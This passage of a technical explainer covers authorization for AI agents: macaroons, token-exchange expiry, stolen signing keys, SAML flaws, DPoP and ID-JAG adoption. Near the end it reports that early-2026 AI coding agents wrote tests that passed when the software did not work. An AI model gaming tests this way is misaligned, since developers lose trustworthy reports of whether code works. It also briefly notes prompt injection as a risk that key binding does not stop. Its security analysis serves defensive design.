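s0 = HMAC(store's secret key, "token 7731: read sales folder until 18:00")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only document hartley-contract")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only until 14:10")
```

The document store calculated s0 when it issued the macaroon. Alice's agent calculates s1 and s2, then sends the research agent the three lines of text and s2. It does not send s0 or s1.

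The research agent can add another restriction by using s2 as the next key. To remove the ten-minute limit, it would need s1, which it can't derive from s2. When the agent calls the document store, the store starts from its secret key, repeats the three calculations and compares the result with s2. If they match, the store checks every restriction. At 14:11 the store refuses the request, while Alice's agent can keep using its original macaroon until 18:00.

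Only the document store can verify this macaroon, because nobody else has the secret key. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so any service with the store's public key can verify the token. Its restrictions are written in a logic language, which helps when several services must interpret them the same way.

Both formats suit agents that split up work quickly. Alice's agent could give 50 research agents access to one document each without making 50 requests to an authorization server. But it could also pass on its original macaroon, since nothing forces it to add restrictions. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token that identifies neither agent, so the store's log would show only that somebody had used token 7731.

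Restrictions also can't turn access to one service into access to another. McGuinness explains that a holder can narrow its authority but can't create the identifier that a different service uses for Alice. He therefore recommends narrowing authority for work inside one company's systems and using a new ID-JAG for work that moves between companies.

| Approach | What a valid credential shows about the chain | Who must be online at a handover | What the recipient learns |
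| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor profile | The latest issuer vouches for the list of actors | The authorization server that issues the new token | All the actors |
| Actor receipts | Which issuer added each actor | The authorization server that adds the actor | All the actors and their issuers |
| Identity continuation | Acme's identity provider approved this step | The identity provider and the party that signs the assertion | The actors, but no chain ID |
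| Transaction token | The company's own token service accepted the request | That token service | The user and details of the request |
| South and colleagues' delegation token | The user authorized the agent within certain limits | Whoever issues the next delegation token | Details of the user and the agent |
| Macaroon or Biscuit | Nobody has removed a restriction | Nobody besides the two agents | The restrictions, but not necessarily the actors |

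For the Hartley contract, Acme would benefit most from identity continuation, because the document store belongs to another company and Acme wants to be able to refuse. A research vendor that divides the work among its own agents could use macaroons or Biscuit internally.

### Expiry and revocation along a chain

Jones treats a client's exchange of one token for another as a single event that creates no close link between the two. The authorization server may consider the old token's expiry when it issues the new one, but the standard doesn't require it to. The old token normally stays valid after the exchange, and cancelling it later doesn't cancel the new one unless the companies involved have built a way to do that.

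Surviving access can therefore add up. Suppose Acme disables Alice at 10:00, immediately after her agent has received a one-hour token for the research service. The research vendor's server and the document company's server don't check with Acme. In the worst case, each party waits until just before its token expires, then exchanges it for a new one with a full hour:

| Token | Latest expiry without a cap | Latest expiry with a cap |
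| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice's agent, for the research service | 11:00 | 11:00 |
| The research agent, for the document store | 12:00 | 11:00 |
| The document store's API, for file storage | 13:00 | 11:00 |

The general rule for n tokens, where L is the lifetime of each, is:

```
without a cap:   longest surviving access = L₁ + L₂ + ... + Lₙ
with a cap:      longest surviving access = L₁
```

With day-long tokens, Alice's access could survive three days in this chain. Any grants the parties hold between exchanges would add their own lifetimes, as in the single-service case. To apply the cap, each authorization server sets the new token to expire at the end of its normal lifetime or when the old token expires, whichever comes first.

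Macaroons have this cap automatically. A holder can add an earlier expiry but can't remove the existing one, so the earliest always applies.

A cap can be inconvenient for longer tasks. If Alice's agent has a five-minute token and passes on the work after four minutes, the research agent gets only one minute. For the research agent to continue, Alice's agent has to renew its own access and then pass on a new token. If Alice's agent has already exited, nobody can do this, and the research agent would have to stop or find another route to the identity provider.

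Identity continuation offers such a route without letting access accumulate between companies. The research agent asks Acme's identity provider for each new ID-JAG, and the provider refuses once Acme has revoked the chain. McGuinness also requires the chain to expire no later than the login and authorization that started it. The document store may still accept an access token it issued shortly before the revocation, but the research agent can't use that token to get another ID-JAG.

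With a macaroon, the document store can cancel token 7731, but this also disables every narrowed copy because they all include the same identifier. To stop only the research agent, the store needs a separate identifier for the research agent's copy. Biscuit provides one for each block of restrictions that a holder adds.

Acme may also want to suspend Alice's agent while Alice keeps her job. Suppose it does so after the research agent has received its token for the document store. The token's subject, Alice, is still a valid employee, and its current actor, the research agent, is still approved. Alice's agent appears only as an earlier actor, which Jones's rule excludes from the store's decision, so the research agent can keep reading. To prevent this, the document company's authorization server has to record which tokens came from Alice's agent and cancel those too.

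## Forged assertions, stolen tokens and dependence on one provider

Every tool that trusts Acme's identity provider accepts assertions signed with the provider's key. Someone who steals Alice's access token for the chat service can act as Alice there until the token expires, but someone who steals the signing key can forge assertions for any of Acme's 200 employees at any of its ten tools and choose when they expire.

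### Stolen signing keys

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, but the attackers went further into far fewer networks. The US government, which blames Russia's foreign intelligence service, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among them. In some of these networks, the attackers stole the key that signed SAML assertions and used it to sign their own, which let them read email in the cloud. Requiring a second factor didn't help, because no login took place at the identity provider.

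The signatures were valid, so the receiving services couldn't have detected the forgeries from the assertions alone. The missing check was to compare the services' logins with the identity provider's log, which had no matching entries for logins made with forged assertions.

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft links to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board. The key was for consumer accounts, but Microsoft's mail system also accepted it for company and government accounts. The system did not check which keys were valid for which accounts, because its developers had assumed that a shared software library did this. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing such keys after the manual process contributed to an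 outage.

A similar mistake is possible with ID-JAGs. Some identity providers serve many customers, or tenants, under one issuer name, and user numbers may be unique only within one tenant. Parecki and colleagues require these providers to add a "tenant" claim identifying the customer when the customer's identity matters to the recipient. A chat service that ignored the claim could give an agent acting for a Globex employee access to the account of an Acme employee with the same user number.

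A thief who forges an ID-JAG also needs a client's credentials at the chat service to use it, which he wouldn't need with a forged SAML assertion. But many services let any developer register an application, so he could register one and put its client ID in the forgery. The chat service can prevent this by keeping its own list of applications that may act for Acme's employees. The list doesn't help if the stolen key also signs ordinary logins, because the thief can then log in to the website as Alice.

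Acme can make the key harder to steal by keeping it in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder who controls the identity provider can still request signatures, but only while he has access. Acme could also compare the unique IDs of the ID-JAGs it has issued with those the chat service has accepted. An accepted ID that Acme never issued would reveal a forgery. The draft doesn't define a way to report these IDs, so the companies would have to arrange one themselves.

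### Errors in checking signatures

An attacker can forge an assertion without the signing key if the receiving service checks signatures incorrectly. Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues (2012) examined 14 major SAML frameworks in *On Breaking SAML* and found critical flaws of this kind in 11, including those of Salesforce and Shibboleth. An XML signature can cover just one part of a document. The vulnerable software verified the signature on one part but didn't check that it was reading the user's identity from that same part.

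The flaws in ruby-saml, a library for Ruby applications, were similar. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that the signature on a SAML assertion covers a block of text containing a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the assertion. The service must check that the signature matches the block and that the hash in that same block matches the assertion. But ruby-saml used two different programs to read the XML, and they could find different blocks in the same document. The signature check could then pass using one block and the hash check using another.

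Anyone with a single valid signature from a company's identity provider could exploit this flaw to log in as any of its users. GitHub found that GitLab, another site for hosting code, was vulnerable. The researchers reported the problem in November 2024, and the maintainer released a fix on 12 March 2025. GitHub knew of no reliable way to detect past attacks, if there were any. Vulners' *CVE-2025-66567 ruby-saml has a SAML authentication bypass due to namespace handling* lists a further flaw in versions up to 1.12.4, where the fix was incomplete.

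GitHub had been considering ruby-saml after researchers found vulnerabilities in its own SAML software. Experienced developers evidently find these checks hard to get right.

JSON Web Tokens (JWTs) largely avoid this problem. A JWT's signature covers the exact text of the header and body, so the service doesn't have to search a document for the signed part. But JWTs don't protect against stolen keys, and a service can still fail to check the issuer, tenant, audience or expiry.

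The header of a JSON Web Token (JWT) specifies how the token is signed. In 2015 the researcher Tim McLean showed that some libraries accepted "none" as the signing method, so an attacker could forge a token without a signature. A service should therefore decide in advance which signing methods it accepts from each issuer.

The encoded headers of the draft's sample ID-JAGs specify HS256, a signing method in which the signer and the recipient share one secret. Anyone who can check such a signature can also create one, so if Acme used the same secret for all ten tools, each tool could forge ID-JAGs for the other nine. The samples are probably placeholders, but developers shouldn't copy their use of HS256.

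In early 2025, researchers at the University of Stuttgart described another weakness, audience injection, which affects the signed JWTs that applications use to authenticate themselves. A malicious server could trick an application into addressing one to an honest server, then use it there to pose as the application. Parecki and colleagues guard against this by requiring each ID-JAG to have exactly one audience, the issuer identifier of the receiving authorization server. The chat service must reject an ID-JAG that lists two audiences, even if one of them is correct.

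### How key binding protects stolen tokens

A thief who steals a valid token doesn't have to forge anything. In September and October 2023, an intruder in Okta's customer-support system gained access to files from 134 customers. Some of the files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to take over the sessions of five customers. Okta didn't check whether the tokens were being used from the administrators' own machines or networks. The tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift in 2025 also worked without proof that Drift was using them.

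DPoP adds such a check by binding a token to a key. With an ID-JAG, it works like this:

1. The vendor's application generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The application requests an ID-JAG and attaches a proof, a small JWT signed with the private key. The proof contains the public key, the address of the request, the time and a unique ID.
3. Acme's identity provider verifies the proof. It then calculates a hash of the public key, called a thumbprint, and includes it in the ID-JAG.
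4. The application sends the ID-JAG to the chat service's authorization server with a new proof, signed with the same key.
5. The authorization server verifies this proof, calculates the thumbprint of its public key and compares it with the one in the ID-JAG. If they differ, or if there is no proof, it refuses the request.
6. If they match, the authorization server can issue an access token bound to the same key. The application then has to attach a new proof to every API call.

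In the draft's example, the thumbprint in the ID-JAG looks like this:

```
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
```

If the identity provider ignores the proof, it returns an ordinary ID-JAG that isn't bound to the application's key. Only the ID-JAG itself shows whether it is bound, so Parecki and colleagues recommend that the application check it for a thumbprint that matches the application's key.

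DPoP stops a thief from using a token he finds in a log file or a stolen database, as long as the private key isn't there too. It fails if he controls the machine on which the agent runs, because he can often copy both the token and the key. If the key is in a chip that never releases it, he can still have the chip sign proofs until he loses access to the machine. DPoP also doesn't help against prompt injection. It doesn't help either if someone steals the identity provider's signing key, because that thief can forge an ID-JAG containing his own key's thumbprint.

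Companies have been adopting DPoP gradually. According to *What Google's DPoP support means for your OAuth app* (Owen, 2026), Google supports it for refresh tokens but still issues access tokens as bearer tokens. This protects the credentials that last longest, but a stolen access token still works until it expires.

Developers can also turn DPoP off by accident. InfoQ's *Server-Side DPoP and Token Exchange in Spring Security 7* warns that applications using version 7.1 of Spring Security, a Java framework, can silently stop enforcing DPoP until developers enable it. Legitimate requests still work, so ordinary tests may not reveal the problem.

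Smith's *OAuth Authorization Server Metadata Parameter for Requiring DPoP* proposes a way for an authorization server to announce that it always requires DPoP when issuing access tokens. On 3 December 2026, Shekh-Yusef asked the OAuth working group whether to adopt the proposal (*Cal for adoption*, 2026).

### Signing the request itself

*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the application sign the API request itself instead of attaching a separate proof. Flanagan reports that the OAuth working group's meeting on 14 September 2026 focused on this proposal, and she describes the underlying question as how much proof should accompany a request.

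A DPoP proof covers the request's type, its main address and the access token, but not the request's contents. Under the new proposal, the signature covers the full address and should also cover a hash of any message. If a faulty gateway changed the text of a summary that Alice's agent was posting, the DPoP proof would still be valid, but a signature that covered the message would let the chat service detect the change. Each signature also contains a single-use random number and a timestamp, so the service can reject requests more than about 30 seconds old.

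The flexibility of message signatures makes mistakes easier. If a signature covers too little of a message, an attacker could attach it to a different one. The receiving service must decide which parts of each request the signature has to cover, whereas DPoP has a shorter, fixed list. Neither method protects against a thief who has both the token and the private key.

Rifaat Shekh-Yusef and Hannes Tschofenig asked the working group to adopt the same proposal in October 2021 (*Call for Adoption*). Justin Richer argued in an email to the group that the proposal should exist alongside DPoP, which could then remain a simple solution to a narrower problem. The July 2026 version is still an individual draft, with an unfinished security section and a note that developers need guidance on which method to use. For now, Acme would do better to ask its tool providers for DPoP, which is already a standard,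 and consider message signatures where altered requests would be especially harmful.

### When the identity provider is unavailable

Acme also depends on its identity provider being available. During an outage, people who have already logged in through SAML can usually keep working, because each service checks its own cookie. Agents can keep using their access tokens until they expire, but then can't get the new ID-JAGs they need to replace them. Shorter token lifetimes therefore make agents lose access sooner.

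If agents renew their tokens only at expiry, and the expiry times are evenly spread, the share without access is:

```
share without access = time since outage began / token lifetime   (at most 100%)
```

| Access-token lifetime | After 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | After 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 8% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 2% | 17% |

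One solution is to renew tokens earlier. If an application replaces its one-hour tokens every 30 minutes, every agent can keep working for at least 30 minutes after an outage begins. This doubles the number of renewals, which a large identity provider should be able to handle.

Acme could also combine short-lived access tokens with longer-lived ID-JAGs. If an ID-JAG lasted one hour and each access token five minutes, an application could keep renewing its access to the chat service for up to an hour by resubmitting the ID-JAG, without contacting Acme's identity provider. If Acme dismissed Alice and notified the chat service, the service could refuse further renewals, and her agent would lose access within five minutes. Without that notification, her agent could keep its access for up to 65 minutes. This arrangement makes sense only for tools that reliably act on such notifications and allow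 applications to reuse ID-JAGs.

Tools should also keep a copy of the identity provider's public keys so that they don't have to fetch them for every check. Mistakes in replacing keys can cause outages too. In March 2021, an automated process at Microsoft removed a signing key that was still in use, and many of its services rejected valid logins for hours. An identity provider should publish a new key well before using it and keep the old one available until every token signed with it has expired.

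Acme shouldn't give its agents backup API keys for outages. These would be the kind of long-lived credentials that central control is meant to replace, and a thief could use them even when the identity provider was working. Most agents can save their work and wait for the provider to recover.

### What the identity provider learns

The identity provider's record of ID-JAG requests helps Acme with security, but it also shows when and how people work. If another company runs the identity provider, that company can see the record too.

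Shorter token lifetimes make the identity provider's record more detailed. If Alice's agent uses the chat service all day and needs a new ID-JAG every five minutes, the identity provider gets 288 requests a day instead of one. More precise permissions also reveal more. A request to read messages reveals little, but a request for the "hartley-support" channel shows which customer Alice is working on. For a legal or medical service, even a file name could be confidential.

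Acme can reduce this by limiting who can read the logs and deleting them after a set period. For especially sensitive tools, the identity provider could approve general access and let the chat service limit the agent to a particular channel. Acme would then have less control over the details, so it has to decide which tools justify giving up that control.

The privacy problem is more serious for consumers. Parecki and colleagues also intend their design for identity providers that serve the public. Such a provider could learn which tools millions of people's agents use and, unlike an employer, could not justify this by a need to protect its own data. Consumers can avoid this by connecting their agents to tools directly through ordinary consent screens, but they must then manage each connection themselves.

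Binding tokens to keys can also make people easier to track. Richer and colleagues warn that if an application uses the same key at several services, those services may be able to link their records about a user. The application can prevent this by using a separate key for each user at each service. The identity provider still receives every request for an ID-JAG, so separate keys don't hide anything from it.

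## Which tools can be reached this way, and what covers the rest

Cross-App Access gives Acme central control only where every party supports it. Before Alice's agent can reach the chat service this way, five things have to be in place:

1. Acme's identity provider can issue ID-JAGs.
2. The vendor's application can request and present them.
3. The chat service's authorization server accepts them in exchange for access tokens.
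4. That server trusts Acme's identity provider and knows the vendor's application as a client.
5. An administrator at Acme has permitted the application to act for users at the chat service.

Auth0 gives a similar list for tools whose users log in through OpenID Connect. If anything is missing, the agent needs another way to get access, such as a consent screen or a pasted API key.

The chat company has most of the programming to do. Anthropic's guide for companies that run MCP servers requires the authorization server to accept ID-JAGs and to list this in its published settings. The server must also store one trusted issuer for each customer's workspace and have Claude's client ID in advance. This rules out dynamic client registration, in which a server automatically gives each new application its own ID. Acme's identity provider puts one fixed client ID into every ID-JAG, and a newly generated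 ID would not match it.

The guide is also stricter than the draft standard. A server must accept each ID-JAG only once, and must refuse the request if it can't check whether the ID-JAG has been used before. The server must also reject HS256, the shared-secret signing method in the draft's samples.

According to WorkOS's *Your app is the other half of agent SSO* (2026), checking an ID-JAG's signature is easier than working out which of the tool's users it refers to. Some of Acme's employees may have opened accounts years before Acme turned on single sign-on, and each additional identity provider uses its own identifiers.

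Administrators also have work to do. To connect Claude to Slack, a company needs Slack's Enterprise+ plan, a Team or Enterprise plan for Claude, and Okta as its identity provider. An owner in Slack installs the Claude app, turns on central authorization and checks the identity provider's address. A Super Admin then enables the connection in Okta, and an owner enables it in Claude. In a large company, these may be three people on different teams. If Acme uses ten tools, carrying out its ten central decisions could require changing settings in 30 places.

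Anthropic has a shortcut for tools that support it. The administrator clicks a button in Claude and approves one consent screen, and Claude sends the issuer's address to the tool. But if the chat company later changes the authentication methods it lists, Claude may present a different client ID, and Acme's agents can lose access until an administrator updates the identity provider.

### Adoption since June 2026

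The Model Context Protocol (MCP) supports this pattern through an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. The MCP project declared it stable on 18 June 2026, with Okta as the first identity provider. By then, Anthropic had implemented it for Claude, and Microsoft had added it to its code editor, Visual Studio Code, as a preview, according to the editor's release notes. Seven companies supported it in their servers: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase.

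Anthropic moved its implementation from beta to general availability on 24 August. On the same day, Okta (2026) released Agent SSO, which adds Cross-App Access to its ordinary single sign-on plans at no extra cost, and Supabase (2026) made its support generally available to customers on its Team and Enterprise plans.

Other identity companies followed within about a week, according to WorkOS's *Three identity vendors shipped the same agent access pattern in eight days* (2026). Auth0, which Okta owns, moved its support for applications that request access from beta to early access on 31 August. Descope announced on 1 September that its product could both issue and accept ID-JAGs.

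Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, is further behind. Two Hitachi engineers who contribute to it wrote on 9 September, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, that version 26.7 can accept ID-JAGs as an experimental feature but that the code for issuing them was still under review. The Keycloak project tells administrators in its guide not to use the experimental feature in production.

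The most recent count comes from Parecki (2026), who listed the following on 9 November:

| Role | Implementations |
| --- | --- |
| Identity providers that issue ID-JAGs | 12 |
| Authorization servers that accept them | 18 |
| Clients | 11 |
| Apps and MCP servers | 34 |
| Gateways | 17 |
| Programming libraries and test tools | 23 |

Parecki also maintains oauth.net, whose list had only ten apps at the end of August, according to WorkOS. Growth from 10 to 34 in ten weeks is fast, even if the two lists don't use exactly the same categories. But 34 is still a tiny share of the services companies use.

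Products on such a list don't always have working support. The August list included Keycloak as an identity provider, although its issuing code hadn't been merged. In June, Okta announced that MCP's official Java library supported the extension, but WorkOS found in September that the project had closed the Java contribution without merging it. Java developers therefore have to write the exchange themselves. The TypeScript, Python and C# libraries do support the extension.

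Another example is Zoom, which was on Parecki's November list. SiliconANGLE's *Okta expands Cross App Access ecosystem to secure AI agent connections* (2026) named it in June among more than 25 software makers that had signed on. But Zoom isn't among the ten tools Anthropic's help page lists as available for companies to connect to Claude this way. Those are the original seven plus Datadog, Notion and Slack.

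The identity provider, the agent and the tool also have to support being used together. Parecki counted 12 identity providers, but according to Anthropic's and Slack's instructions, Claude's central authorization worked only with Okta. If Acme used Ping for its logins, its identity provider could issue ID-JAGs, its agent could present them and its chat service could accept them, but Acme still couldn't use the three together.

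According to Okta's *Product Innovation* (2026), Okta's agent-management product, which requires a separate subscription, has worked with outside identity providers such as Ping and Descope since 13 November, provided that they support Cross-App Access.

None of these numbers measure use. Okta says more than 20,000 customers use the product that now includes Agent SSO, but a customer can have the feature without turning it on. Okta (2026) also named Ramp, Webflow and HubSpot as participants in the beta. No independent figures seem to exist for how many companies have moved their agents to this pattern, or how many connections still go through consent screens and static keys.

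The ID-JAG standard is also still changing. Parecki announced version 06 of the draft on 30 October, so companies that built their software to version 04 should check the differences.

Even with a supported tool, Acme has to turn off the other routes. When a tool has both central authorization and individual sign-in enabled, Claude tries the central route first and asks the employee to sign in individually if that fails. This fallback keeps people working during an outage, but Acme's identity provider doesn't control it. An administrator can require the central route for a tool, but employees can still add personal connections to other services, so Acme needs a separate rule for those.

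### Why the tool must already trust the identity provider

The pattern that Parecki and colleagues describe relies on the trust that Acme and the chat service already established for single sign-on. A signature alone wouldn't be enough, because anyone can set up a server that signs statements about Alice. The pattern doesn't help two companies that haven't established that trust.

Small firms often have no identity provider, or don't pay for the plans that support one. Anthropic is testing an alternative for them in which Claude issues the assertion itself. Each organisation gets its own issuer address, and each assertion lasts at most a minute. If the firm removes someone from its Claude organisation, Claude stops signing assertions about that person.

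The tool has to match people by email address in this arrangement because it doesn't know the user numbers that Claude assigns. As in the Globex example, an administrator at another company could have his own identity provider sign an assertion with Alice's email address. Anthropic therefore tells services to look for a matching user only within the workspace that registered the issuer. The service must also have verified the user's address, or the workspace must have verified the email domain.

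With Claude as the issuer, the firm also loses a check by a separate company, because Anthropic both runs the agent and vouches for the person it acts for. The arrangement is also hard to extend to a second vendor because, under Anthropic's guide, each workspace can trust only one issuer. If two AI vendors each wanted to vouch for their own users, the chat service could accept only one. The ID-JAG draft has no such limit, as its co-author McGuinness points out, but a service that accepts several issuers has to link accounts and apply policies across all of them.

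Consumers usually don't have an administrator to approve connections for them, so a person who wants her own agent to order food or send an invoice still has to log in and consent at each service. Newer software at least removes the need to register each agent manually. FusionAuth 1.70 lets a business accept AI applications automatically under rules it sets, using the web-address client IDs that Parecki and Smith proposed (The IT Nerd, *FusionAuth 1.70 Lets Companies Securely Open Their Apps to Customers’ AI Agents*, 2026). The customer then signs in and approves the access.

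Unfamiliar services are the hardest case. Suppose Alice's agent is researching Hartley and finds a credit-report service that Acme has never used. The service can identify the vendor's software from its web address, but it has no account for Alice and no reason to trust Acme's identity provider, so someone at Acme has to open an account and agree to the terms before the agent can continue. Acme would probably want a person to make that decision anyway if the service charges money or will receive customer data.

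### McGuinness's case for other issuers

McGuinness argues that an ID-JAG can come from any issuer that the receiving service already trusts for logins and whose identifiers it can match to accounts, and that people are wrong to think only an employer's identity provider can issue one. An employer's identity provider often meets these conditions, but so can a platform that manages logins for a product's customers, or a code-hosting site.

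He gives an example that doesn't involve an employer. A developer logs in to a code-hosting site, and her automated build needs to upload a package to a registry that already accepts logins from that site. The build exchanges the site's identity token for an ID-JAG and presents it to the registry, which issues an access token limited to the upload. The build system doesn't need to store a separate registry credential.

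The same reasoning applies inside a product that has its own identity system. Alice might log in to the customer-records service through Acme, while the service's internal components trust only the service's own login platform. That platform would then issue the ID-JAGs for those components. It has a record of which workspace and account Alice is using, which Acme's identity provider may lack. McGuinness also describes a support engineer who needs temporary access to a customer's account. Her employer can confirm who she is, but the product's own system is more likely to have a record of which support ticket she is working on and when her permission ends.

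These uses need three kinds of trust:

- The receiving service must trust the issuer to identify its users.
- It must recognise the client that presents the ID-JAG.
- It must have a policy for what that client may request.

The issuer also has to translate identifiers correctly. If the customer-records service's platform mapped Acme's user number to the wrong local account, every component behind it would accept the mistake.

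He acknowledges that without the consent screen, users may no longer know which services an agent can reach, unless the provider tells them in some other way. But he doesn't think ID-JAGs give the identity provider much new power. A provider that a service trusts for logins could already sign in as the user and click through the consent screen without her. An ID-JAG makes the access explicit, so others can review it.

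He is right about what a dishonest provider could do, but an honest provider can still set a bad policy, and a consent screen gives the user some chance to notice. At Acme, administrators take over responsibility for catching such mistakes, and they have a reason to protect the company's data. For consumers, the provider would have to show users which tools their agents can reach and let them turn those tools off. The argument is therefore strongest for developers and business products, and weaker for consumers until providers offer such controls.

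### Consent screens, vaults and gateways

For a tool that doesn't accept ID-JAGs, ordinary OAuth consent is usually the easiest alternative, because many tools already support it. But it brings back a separate consent for each employee and tool, and the vendor's application holds a refresh token for each consent.

A credential vault stores those tokens, and a gateway between the agent and the tools adds the right one to each request, so the agent doesn't handle them. *What I Learned Building an Identity Broker With Coding Agents* (Brennenstuhl, 2026) describes such a system, which Brennenstuhl and Magnus Jungsbluth built at the online retailer Zalando. They put the first MCP server behind it in March 2026, had their first users in April, and released the source code in September under the permissive MIT licence.

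They wanted to avoid shared accounts in which one agent holds long-lived credentials and several people use it. Such an agent acts with the combined permissions of all its users, and nobody can tell whose request caused an action. With Zalando's broker, a connection for Alice would work like this:

1. Alice chooses an agent, a service and a set of permissions. She can also set an expiry date.
2. The broker keeps the service's token for her in encrypted form.
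3. The agent makes a request through the gateway, using its own token.
4. The gateway exchanges the agent's token for Alice's token at the service, and uses that token for the call.

The agent never receives the service's token, so a malicious message can't trick the agent into revealing it. But prompt injection can still cause harm within the permissions Alice chose.

Alice can revoke the agent's access in one place, the broker. The tool doesn't have to change anything, because it receives an ordinary OAuth token. But that token may remain valid after Alice revokes access, so if someone has copied it, the tool also has to cancel it.

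The broker is also an attractive target, because it stores the same kind of credentials that the attacker took from Drift. Encryption helps only if the thief can't get the decryption key. The quality of the broker's software therefore matters a great deal. Brennenstuhl reports that he and Jungsbluth wrote it with AI coding agents, and that early 2026 models regularly produced tests that passed even when the software didn't work. They now require a test to fail before anyone writes the code that makes it pass, and they require a complete test of each feature.

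Companies can also buy these components. Okta made its own gateway generally available on 8 October. Since August, Auth0's Token Vault has had an early-access feature that requests narrower permissions for each task than the user originally granted. Another, from July, lets background agents get tokens without an active user session, which would suit Acme's night agent.

### Workload identity federation and verifiable credentials

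Workload identity federation lets a tool accept the short-lived credentials that a platform gives to its running programs, such as the SPIFFE credentials described earlier. The agent then doesn't need a separate secret for the tool. Keycloak supports a version of this for production use. According to the release notes in CCC Hamburg's *Update Keycloak packages to v26.6.0*, a client can log in with credentials from another issuer, so administrators no longer have to create and manage a secret for each client.

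This also requires the tool to trust the platform's issuer in advance. It identifies the software but not Alice, so it suits the night agent better than an agent that works with her permissions.

Verifiable credentials are signed statements that people or organisations keep themselves and present when needed. The recipient checks the issuer's signature without having to contact the issuer during the login. These credentials could help with unfamiliar services. For instance, the credit-report service might not recognise Acme's identity provider but might accept a credential from a public business register.

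The service would still have to decide which issuers to trust. Proof of Alice's identity wouldn't show that she had authorized the agent, so she would also need something like South and colleagues' delegation token. Products are at an early stage and mostly concern people. Biometric Update's *Okta upgrade of agentic AI capabilities includes support for mDLs digital IDs* reports that Okta planned to let businesses verify mobile driving licences, with early access in the fourth quarter of 2026. A driving licence can help confirm that an employee is real, but it doesn't give her agent access to an API.

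| Method | Who holds the lasting secret | Who can cut off access | What the tool must change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ID-JAG | The vendor's application | Acme, by refusing new ID-JAGs; the tool, by cancelling tokens | Accept ID-JAGs and match users |
| Consent by each user | The vendor's application, with a token for each user and tool | The user or the tool | Nothing, if it supports OAuth |
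| Vault and gateway | The vault | The user or the vault's administrator; the tool, by cancelling the stored token | Nothing |
| Workload identity federation | The platform that runs the agent | The platform or the tool | Trust the platform and give the agent its own permissions |
| Verifiable credential | The person or organisation that presents it | The issuer, if the tool checks for cancelled credentials; the tool itself | Verify credentials and choose which issuers to trust |

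Acme will probably need several of these at once. If four of its ten tools accept ID-JAGs, it can use central authorization for those four and put a gateway in front of the other six. The gateway can log the agents' calls, which Acme's identity provider can't do even with ID-JAGs. Acme should still ask the vendors of the other six to support ID-JAGs, because until they do, the vault has to keep long-lived tokens for their tools. Where possible, it should also stop employees from creating API keys for those tools, since an agent with its own key can bypass the gateway.
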